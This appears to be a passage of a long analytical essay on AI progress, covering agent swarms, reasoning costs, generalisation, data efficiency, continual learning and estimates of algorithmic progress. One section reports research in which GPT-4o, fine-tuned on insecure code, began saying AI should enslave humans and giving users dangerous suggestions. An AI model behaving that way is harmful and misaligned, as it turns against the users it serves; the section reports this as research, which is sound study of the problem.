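Naam compares experimental results with the assumptions in forecasts of very fast AI progress. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling effective research labour speeds up software progress about 2.6 times. Naam scales the curves so that each shows the same gain from one to ten agents. By 100 agents, the experimental curves are already far below the assumed ones. He then extends the curves to a billion agents, which is a very long extrapolation from what he says is less data than he would like. Part of the gap may also arise because "effective labour" is not quite the same as the number of agents.

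In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, most of the improvement came between one agent and ten, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*. Given two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said he had no evidence that the Navier–Stokes proof needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't checked because such runs cost so much. Brown said he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent" and credited the underlying model instead.

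Adding agents can even make results worse. Azhar and Warren (2026), in *Why one AI is better than four*, describe an Anthropic experiment in which four agents had to reach a decision together. The evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them held the facts that pointed to the right one. Groups from most model families chose correctly in 17 to 36% of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of runs, and nobody seems to know why. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* found that using multiple agents brought large gains on tasks that split into separate parts, but sometimes losses on tasks where each step depends on the last.

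A September paper by researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley provides the best evidence against Naam's view that a single agent with enough time should catch up with a team. Understanding AI reports that teams beat single agents on certain benchmarks even when the single agent had plenty of time and resources, and that the single agent couldn't do one task at all. Teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress. These are only a few examples, however.

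Speed can also amount to ability in practice, because few people would let one agent run for years to see whether it solves a problem. Toby Ord estimates that groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents work at a speed proportional to their number raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, much like human teams. On that estimate, 10,000 agents are 100 to 630 times as fast as one, and a single agent would need between one and six years to do what they did in 88 hours. This is only a rough illustration, because a different model found the Navier–Stokes proof.

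Training agents to cooperate may improve these returns. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicted that trained cooperation would replace elaborate prompts for coordinating agents. Brown has since said that OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them messaging tools. Older reasoning models had learned to work alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. If the experiments behind Naam's curves used these older models, newer ones could do better.

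### What a better answer costs

Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. On the Standard harness, running Astra with no reasoning was cheapest per token but cost nearly twice as much overall as maximum reasoning, presumably because it needed more moves.

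Higher prices per token can mislead in the same way. Astra's tokens cost two and a half times as much as Sol's, but TNW reports that a task at maximum effort costs only 75% more, which suggests Astra uses roughly 30% fewer tokens. Repeated attempts sometimes save money too. Bradley Brown's team found that five attempts by the cheap DeepSeek model fixed more bugs than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cost less.

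In his analysis of reinforcement learning, Ord raised the worry that much of the recent progress depends on longer reasoning, which developers pay for on every request. That cost seems to fall quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of difficult science questions had fallen about 40-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs 30 times as much because of longer reasoning would return to its old price in about 11 months.

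The cost per puzzle fell even more steeply on the earlier ARC-AGI-1 test, which uses static puzzles. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64, or about 390 times less. But the foundation believes that developers have by now trained leading models on a lot of ARC-style data, deliberately or not. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the test's numbering of colours in its reasoning without having been told it. Some of the saving may therefore be specific to these puzzles.

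Epoch AI's figures measure the price of an ability after some model has it, while Ord is concerned with the price of reaching the next one, so both can be right. A company that answers millions of routine questions can wait a year for the price to fall, and will care mostly about Epoch AI's figures. A laboratory trying to prove a new theorem, or to use its best model for research on the next one, has to pay the frontier price.

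## Where the generality stops

Gradient descent works on almost any task, but a model trained with it can still have strange gaps. Ilya Sutskever described one in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. A programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the fix creates a second bug. The programmer points this out, and the model fixes the second bug by bringing back the first. Models that did this also did extremely well on hard tests, a combination that is rare in people.

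### Skills added one at a time

Patel thinks such gaps persist because developers have to add so many skills separately. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he points to companies that build practice environments where AI models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel, whereas people don't have to rehearse every program they might use. He also recalls a biologist who had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks the researcher missed that people are useful because they don't need a new training set for each laboratory's way of preparing slides.

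Patel argues that training models in specific job skills is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't. But a developer can reasonably pay to teach a model spreadsheet skills that sell this year while also working on a model that learns better. Patel accepts that it's efficient to teach a common tool once and copy the result. His better point is that most jobs also depend on knowledge of one company or client, which nobody can build in beforehand.

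Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, describes the same kind of work in his letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. To improve a model in one programming language or one area of medicine, researchers find or generate data for it, then clean and paraphrase that data. Teaching a model to use a browser takes even more work, because developers have to build many simulated environments. Ng still expects rapid progress, because the piecemeal improvements add up and models generalise to some extent.

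Sutskever suspects that developers also choose practice tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on. He compares two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks models are like the first, but even more extreme. He therefore expects that another hundredfold increase in scale would improve models but not transform what they can do. The mathematics results of autumn 2026 don't refute him, because mathematics is one of the subjects developers train on most heavily.

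### Learning from what people wrote

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to the training material. In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports. He thinks a system has to learn how the physical world behaves, not just which word comes next. Kurir's *Pametniji od pacova* gives his example of a pen balanced on a fingertip. A small child knows that the pen will fall, although nobody can predict in which direction. LeCun says ChatGPT would try to calculate one precise outcome. That seems unfair to language models, which work with probabilities and can easily express uncertainty. The objection is stronger against video generators, which have to produce every pixel of one particular fall.

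Richard Sutton objects that text shows what people said, not what happened afterwards. He told Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, that a model trained on text has no goal, and so no standard for judging whether an answer is right. Patel replied that imitation gives a model a starting point for learning by trial and error, and that this combination had already produced a gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad. Sutton thinks mathematics is a special case because the consequences of a step follow from rules, while consequences in the world have to be observed.

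Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks weakens Sutton's objection more than he allows, because the model learns from whether the program it wrote ran or the order it placed went through. But this learning normally ends when the developer releases the model, which is Sutton's main complaint.

The critics make three separate claims: models transfer poorly to unfamiliar tasks, they need far more data than people do, and they don't retain what they learn during use. A model could have any one of these weaknesses without the others. For example, a model that needed far more data than a person could still apply what it learned to a wide range of tasks.

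### Unfamiliar tasks

*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests transfer by keeping the problem and changing the programming language. The best models solved all 80 of its short problems in Python or JavaScript. The researchers then asked five models for solutions in esoteric languages, which people invent mostly for fun and which rarely appear in training data. In the easiest of these, Befunge-98, the best result with any of five prompting methods was 11.2%, or nine problems. A competent programmer would also struggle at first, but the test shows that the models' programming skill depended heavily on the language.

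Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reported a contrary result. Using the same problem statements, it found that coding agents could adapt by metaprogramming, or writing a program that generates the required program. For instance, an agent can write Python that generates Befunge code. This is a real way of coping with an unfamiliar task, although it relies heavily on a familiar language. The result suggests that part of the original failure came from making models write the unfamiliar code directly.

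Other researchers have trained a model in one field and tested it in others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on about 47,000 mathematics problems also improved other kinds of reasoning, whereas fine-tuning on worked solutions often made models worse at tasks that don't involve reasoning. Cheng and colleagues used problems from the same collection but found that the effect on other subjects depended on the starting model. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved programming but did not help in every other subject.

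One explanation for why training can make a model worse at some problems is that training makes successful strategies more common, and the model also favors them on problems that look similar. If training rewards algebra, the model may use algebra on a problem that needs a search through every case, and do worse than before. The theory assumes a fixed library of strategies, so we can't use it to determine whether training ever adds a new one.

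The best evidence for broad transfer is *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026). The researchers further trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles alone, first with worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. The share of hard olympiad problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. This training contained no mathematics, but pretraining almost certainly did, so the puzzles may have taught the model to make better use of mathematics it already knew.

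*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) also found limited transfer between fields. Training on other fields improved the model's performance in mathematics, programming and science, but its performance in logic, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly when it trained on them directly. The researchers think this is because pretraining had already covered mathematics, programming and science thoroughly. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports consistent transfer between tasks of the same kind, which is a much weaker form of generality than transfer between fields.

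Sutton goes further and says that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalise well, so researchers have to keep adjusting networks until they do. Wilson's evidence supports the claim about gradient descent, since networks found by random search did about as well on new data as those trained with it. But it also suggests that networks tend towards simple functions without anyone tuning them to, so researchers' adjustments can't fully explain why networks generalise.

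### Insecure code and unrelated behaviour

Training sometimes transfers much further than anyone wanted. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The examples contained no opinions or advice. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to a chosen set of ordinary questions about 20% of the time. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or suggested dangerous things to a bored user. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to the same questions.

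Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples asked for it for a computer-security class, so the flaws alone weren't enough. The model seems to have learned something closer to "this assistant harms its users" than "write code with this flaw". The effect was weaker in other models, at about 5% in one open Qwen model.

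The team found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results without saying which were real, and those researchers rated the actual findings as very surprising.

A model that fails in an unfamiliar programming language can therefore still generalise from code to conversation. The difference is probably that pretraining had already taught GPT-4o what a malicious character sounds like, so fine-tuning only had to make that character more likely. OpenAI researchers later found internal features for such a "persona" and showed that brief training on good examples largely reversed the change, which supports this explanation.

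### How much more data models need

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, or 110,000 times the 100 million figure. In Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, LeCun describes 30 trillion tokens as typical, which is about 225,000 times that figure. He says a person reading 12 hours a day would need 400,000 years to read that much text.

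But children take in more than words. Kiến Thức's *bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* reports LeCun's estimate that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and received roughly 100 terabytes through the eyes. Twenty trillion tokens of text take up about 60 terabytes. There is no gap by this measure, but a byte of video isn't equivalent to a byte of text, since much of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak well, so vision can't account for most of the difference in language.

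A 13-year-old also knows far less law, medicine and Portuguese than Llama does. A fairer comparison is how much text a model needs to reach a child's level. In the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, the winning models trained on no more than 100 million words, going over them many times. On the competition's tests, which largely covered grammar and language understanding, they outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. They still couldn't hold a conversation the way a teenager can.

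Better training methods could narrow the gap. Konwoo Kim and colleagues estimated a fivefold saving for scarce text. If that held at Llama's scale, it would reduce a gap of 110,000 to 22,000.

In a more direct comparison in 2025, Archana Warrier and colleagues let 517 people and three leading models explore small grid worlds without being told the rules, then gave them 129 tasks to test what they had learned. The people did better. The best contrary result is that GPT-6 Astra has since finished most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than the median person. After enough pretraining, a model can apparently learn a small new world about as efficiently as people do, so the enormous gap is mainly in the pretraining.

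Driving shows a similar gap. A reporter for Transformer qualified for a licence in Florida after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles, and billions more in simulation.

### A better algorithm or a head start

Some researchers read the gap as proof that much better learning algorithms exist, because the brain must be using one. Others reply that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. Sutskever accepts much of this for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. He thinks that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive. But our ancestors didn't need to program, and he argues that if people still learn mathematics and programming quickly, they probably have a better way of learning. He says he has ideas about what it is but won't discuss them. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3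 billion.

People may learn these subjects by reusing older abilities such as spatial reasoning, so recent skills aren't a clean test. The size of the genome gives some support to Sutskever's view, though. The genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, while Llama's weights take up about 810 gigabytes. Evolution can't have passed on anything like a pretrained network, but it could have passed on a good learning rule, a useful brain layout and a set of drives, which engineers could in principle copy.

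That still wouldn't make the improvement easy to find. Discovering even a short set of instructions can take an enormous search, and evolution's search lasted hundreds of millions of years.

The brain may also get more from each word by doing more computation on it, a possibility Sutskever raises too. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain. Over 13 years, that comes to about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations for each word a child hears, more than a thousand times what Llama used per word in training. Most of that activity has nothing to do with language, and Carlsmith's estimate is very uncertain. But if it's roughly right, closing some of the gap in data efficiency would take a lot of compute.

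### Learning that lasts

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) says that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. When the world changes, engineers have to collect new data and retrain the models.

The obvious remedy is to keep updating the weights, but this tends to damage what the model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured it in 2025 by teaching a language model new facts and then testing it on unrelated general-knowledge questions. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score on those questions by 89%, and a common method that trains only a small set of added weights lowered it by 71%. The team's own method used a model with a large table of memory entries and updated only the entries most specific to the new facts. The score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally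 well. This is encouraging, though teaching facts to a small model is much easier than teaching a model to do a job.

Networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn. In a 2024 paper in Nature, Sutton and colleagues trained a network to tell apart one pair of image classes after another. Its accuracy on new pairs fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th pair, about the same as a linear model. They prevented the decline with continual backpropagation, which keeps replacing a few little-used units with new random ones.

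In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He would also give each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. His co-founder at the start-up Oak Lab, Khurram Javed, says developers couldn't add these methods to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch.

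Some products do update their models' weights from use. Javed gives the example of Cursor, a coding company that collects data from many users and updates its models in batches. He considers this inefficient for someone who wants to teach a model something specific to their own work.

The learning may not need to happen in the weights. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Richard Sutton* argues that a system can learn continually even if the language model inside it doesn't, for example by keeping notes. One reader's reply to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* imagines tens of thousands of copies that gather experience, build training environments and update a shared model. The copies might need 1,000 times as much data as a person and still learn a job sooner. The reader admits that this wouldn't work for winning a war, because it isn't possible to practise in 1,000 wars. Patel expects human-level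 continual learning to take another five to ten years, with partial versions arriving much earlier.

### What the alternatives have shown

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1 billion in its first funding round. The company is developing world models, which predict how a situation will change, including after an action. LeCun's design, JEPA, predicts a compressed description instead of every pixel. For the balanced pen, it would predict that the pen will fall, but not which way. Kurir reports that AMI could apply its model in industry as early as next year.

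The best result for this design so far comes from Meta's V-JEPA 2 in 2025. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new settings, succeeding in 65 to 80% of attempts. That is very little robot data, but a million hours is about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates worlds that a user can explore, but they stay consistent for only a few minutes.

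Learning from experience has produced strong results in games. Dreamer, published in Nature in 2025, learns a world model and practises inside it. With the same settings it handled more than 150 tasks, and it was the first program to find diamonds in *Minecraft* without human examples. DeepMind's MuZero learned a model and planned with it in chess and Go in 2019, which contradicts Sutton's statement to Sequoia Capital that no system in the field does this. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does so with abstractions it discovered itself, is easier to defend. Oak Lab wants to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, which Javed says is impossible with current technology.

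Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, but its rules apply only to geometry. A language model that writes proofs for Lean to check could also be called neurosymbolic. That combination has produced far more new mathematics than any system built to replace language models.

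## How much better algorithms have contributed, and which ones

When the transformer was introduced in 2017, the standard network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier token directly. Researchers switched to transformers within a few years and have since replaced many of the original parts. It's hard to say how much these changes contributed, because developers were also increasing compute several-fold a year.

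In some fields of computing, researchers can separate the effects of better algorithms and better hardware by pairing old versions of one with new versions of the other. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers ran modern programs for solving logic problems on hardware from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on modern hardware. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so twenty years of better algorithms had helped roughly as much as twenty years of better chips. Nobody seems to have done this for language models at full scale, since it would mean spending a frontier training budget on an obsolete design.

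### Compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute

Davidson and colleagues treated a technique's compute-equivalent gain as a single number, such as 5. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function f of compute. If the old method with compute C performs as well as the new method with compute C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at that scale.

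Suppose the loss above the floor is C^−0.05 with an old method and C^−0.06 with a new one, with C counted in some convenient unit. The new method matches the old one when it uses C^(5/6), so it saves a factor of

f(C) = C / C^(5/6) = C^(1/6)

At C = 10⁶ the new method saves 10 times. At C = 10¹² it saves 100 times.

A developer whose compute grows fourfold a year takes about ten years to get from 10⁶ to 10¹², and during that time the saving grows by about 26% a year. Anyone comparing the developer's models with the old method would record steady algorithmic progress, even though nobody had discovered anything since the start. If the two exponents were equal, the saving would be the same at every scale.

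### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho and colleagues worked from published results. They collected test losses for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, along with each model's size, amount of training text and release date. They then assumed that parameters and text became more valuable every year:

effective parameters = N × e^(gt)
effective tokens = D × e^(ht)

where t is the number of years since a starting date. They put these into Hoffmann's formula in place of N and D and looked for the rates g and h that best fitted the models. (They left out the floor, which their data could not pin down.)

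Ho's team's preferred estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year. At that rate, the gain over ten years is about 20,000-fold, and Gundlach and colleagues give the total for 2012 to 2023 as 22,000-fold. The 95% interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a ten-year gain of between about 340-fold and 100 million-fold. Even so, Ho's team concluded that growth in compute had improved the models more than better algorithms had.

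In the formula, better algorithms help all models from the same date equally, whatever their size. The team also tried versions in which the scaling exponents could change, and these fitted almost as well. So the data could not really distinguish a long series of discoveries from a few discoveries that became more valuable as budgets grew.

Another problem, which Parker Whitfill pointed out in 2025, is that the developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, so the fit can attribute the effect of one to the other. He argued that correcting for this might lower the estimate by about a factor of ten.

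### Rebuilding the old methods

Gundlach and colleagues mixed old and new parts in a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one part at a time for an alternative and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Part | Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | Applying it before each layer's computation instead of after | 1.87× |
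| Optimiser, which turns slopes into weight changes | From plain gradient descent with momentum to AdamW, which adapts the step for each weight | 1.67× |
| Positional encoding, which marks the order of tokens | From fixed wave patterns to rotations | 1.44× |
| Activation function, which each unit applies to its sum | From GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Type of normalisation | From LayerNorm to the simpler RMSNorm | 1.09× |
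| Learning-rate schedule | Choosing among three common ones | under 1.05× |

None of these changes halves the compute, and their gains overlap. The researchers rebuilt something close to the 2017 transformer by reverting the modern version's activation function, normalisation, positional encoding and schedule together. Based on the product of the separate gains, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but the fitted curves showed only 1.33 times. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, while the measured gain was 7.9.

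They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. An old part works badly with new parts that suit its replacement, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributed. The amount of overlap is uncertain. For the changes since 2017, lines fitted through many runs give 1.33, while individual training curves give 2.7.

The researchers then trained each design at a range of sizes to see how the savings changed. Assuming a floor of 1.9 below which loss can't fall, they found that the remaining loss fell as compute to the power −0.093 for the modern transformer, −0.089 for the rebuilt 2017 version and −0.067 for the LSTM. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer changed the exponent much more than years of later tweaks did. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29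 times as much to get within 2.5.

Extending the curves to the budgets of 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold. Ho's team had attributed a 60-fold gain to the transformer, and another group had estimated a gain of 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ operations, so the estimates agree fairly well at that scale. Droppo and Elibol also found in 2021 that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs on speech.

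The other change that depends on scale is the move from OpenAI's 2020 advice on model size to the Chinchilla law. The two recipes perform much alike at the sizes OpenAI tested and diverge above them, which may be why the mistake lasted two years. Putting everything together at a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations gives:

| Change | Gain | Doublings of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 8.5 |
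| OpenAI's 2020 advice to the Chinchilla law | 3.7× | 1.9 |
| Changes whose gain doesn't depend on scale | 2.6× | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360× | 11.7 |

Because the gains multiply, doublings are the fair unit for comparing them. By that count, two changes produced 88% of the reconstructed progress. The third row amounts to only about 9% a year over eleven years, even including a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. The researchers took that factor from other studies because the design is hard to test in small networks.

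A small developer would have gained far less than 3,360-fold. For a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations, the tested changes cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, and including generous estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenizers raises that factor to about 76.

Whether algorithms appear to improve at all can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing compute. The models' efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

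### How far to trust the reconstruction

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. At 40 training tokens per parameter, the usual rule for estimating training compute gives about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the curves to roughly 65,000 times as much compute. Over that distance, a small error in the slope makes a large difference. When the researchers changed the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% either way, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, compared with the 22,000 they set out to explain.

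The comparison may also underrate LSTMs. Researchers needed years to learn how to scale transformers properly, and hardly anyone has tried as hard with LSTMs. The team tuned the learning rate for each design and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than their one-layer version, but they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change the slope. They also had to assume that developers followed OpenAI's 2020 advice, and for many models outsiders don't know whether they did.

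The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the doublings when the researchers varied the exponents, so the estimate of their share is more robust than the estimate of the total. I don't consider this settled, though, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) overstates the evidence for a bias towards large scale by calling it conclusive. The paper argues more persuasively that researchers with fixed compute might find algorithms that made better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The bias in the record since 2012 may therefore partly reflect what well-funded developers were looking for.

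### Comparing released models

Two other studies compare models that companies have actually released. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is what extra compute buys and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they needed models that differ in compute but share a recipe, and they had enough data for only three families, all from Meta. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 a year.

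The answer depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family gives about 4 a year and Llama 3.1 gives about 20, because when extra compute helps less, better methods must explain more of the improvement. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. The formula also assumes k is the same every year, so it can't account for a method like the transformer that steepens the slope.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied how much a model's performance depends on who trains it. They split the scores of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, into contributions from compute, release period, developer and everything else. Between the first period and the last, progress shared by the whole field had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5, or by about 3.4 a year.

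That annual rate is less reliable than it looks. The study covers three periods, and its coefficients imply a 7.8-fold gain by the second and a 7.5-fold gain by the third, so all the measured progress came by the second period. Among the ten major developers alone, the shared gain was about 2.2-fold and not statistically distinguishable from no gain.

Differences between developers were much larger. The most efficient needed up to 61 times less compute than the small developers used as the baseline. Microsoft was near the top at 60.5, while DeepSeek's figure was 2.3. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. Some of this variation must come from specialisation or measurement error, but it also suggests that many developers could improve by copying what others, or their own colleagues, already do.

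Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Their leading example is GPT-4.5, which they list at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, based on an outside estimate. That looks too high, since it is about what OpenAI's newer Abilene site could perform. Compute remained the main factor when they dropped all such estimates. They also excluded reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute those models use while answering. This is reasonable, but it leaves out one of the period's biggest improvements. Adding ten reasoning models back reduced the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress, though scale remained the main factor.

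### Better data and borrowed compute

These comparisons of released models don't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text, but *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) does. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose a public model recipe and a public body of text, then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text. In training runs of 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

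The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers were training classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that such work on data explains most of the measured gains, but notes that new algorithms, including those for reinforcement learning, seemed to be contributing more than before.

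The newest text and recipe together gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying their separate gains would give 44-fold, so these improvements overlap too. Patel and Han warn that the balance between text and recipe may differ at the frontier. Large models have spare capacity for mediocre text, and many recipe changes are meant mainly to keep huge training runs from failing, a benefit that can't be seen in a small experiment. Their tests also used fairly easy English questions, mostly multiple-choice.

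Distillation makes the contribution of better algorithms even harder to measure. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. That is a 33-fold saving if one ignores the compute used to train BERT. Anyone who can use an existing model as a teacher does save that much. But the method doesn't show how to train the teacher with less compute, and most estimates of training compute leave the teacher out.

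### Prices at fixed performance

Another approach is to track the price of a given level of performance. Cheaper chips and competition also lower prices, so *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach and others, looked at open models, which any company can host, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. It estimates that the remaining gain is about 3-fold a year.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats this figure and Ho's 2.7 as agreeing because they are close, and pools them. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks the match is a coincidence, because one figure is about training and the other about running a finished model. He attributes most of the fall in price to distillation, which lets small models gain abilities from ever better large ones. His explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the two figures could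 easily diverge in future.

### Why published rates run from 3 to 60

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives the range of published estimates as 3- to 60-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly 2- to 6-fold. The main central estimates for training are:

| Estimate | What it compares | Years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and text at 10¹⁹ operations | 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
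| Gundlach and colleagues | Rebuilt designs, extended to growing budgets | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Test loss of published models | 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores, without reasoning models | 2022–2025 | about 3.4× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scores, without distilled models | up to 2025 | 6× |
| Scher | Compute used by successive models at a fixed capability | up to 2025 | 16× |

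The low figures mostly come from small models or from pretraining alone. The higher ones use recent benchmark scores, which include some gains from later training stages and from text chosen to resemble the tests. Epoch AI lists Aaron Scher's median of 16, with a personal guess of 20 and an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Sixty is above the central estimates but well within that interval.

Scher picks a capability level and tracks how little compute successive models needed to reach it. Because there are few models at each level, a single pair can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 244-million-fold. The comparison mostly reflects a difference between two companies, which Mertens and colleagues would count separately from progress over time.

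Estimates from people inside AI companies may include other kinds of gains. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that algorithmic progress was about 4-fold a year, including more efficient use of hardware. Byrnes suspects that this counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers restore it to 60%. Their work is valuable, but an outsider who has already counted the extra chips at 60% utilisation shouldn't add another 1.5-fold for algorithms. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, so his suspicion rests on a guess about what Amodei meant.

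The best estimate depends on what someone wants to know. A university laboratory with a fixed, modest budget should use Patel and Han's 1.6 or the small-scale savings that Gundlach's team measured. A company planning a much larger run should expect more from the same methods. But it can't multiply Ho's 2.7 by its growth in compute and assume that the product would hold if spending stopped growing, because part of the 2.7 probably exists only because budgets were growing.

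A government that bans training above some amount of compute needs the highest credible estimate of algorithmic progress, including distillation, because a small developer can use an existing large model to train its own. Scher's estimate of 16 is therefore more relevant here than Ho's 2.7, despite its enormous error. Someone asking how soon a rival could catch up should look at the differences between developers, and a customer deciding whether to wait a year should look at prices.

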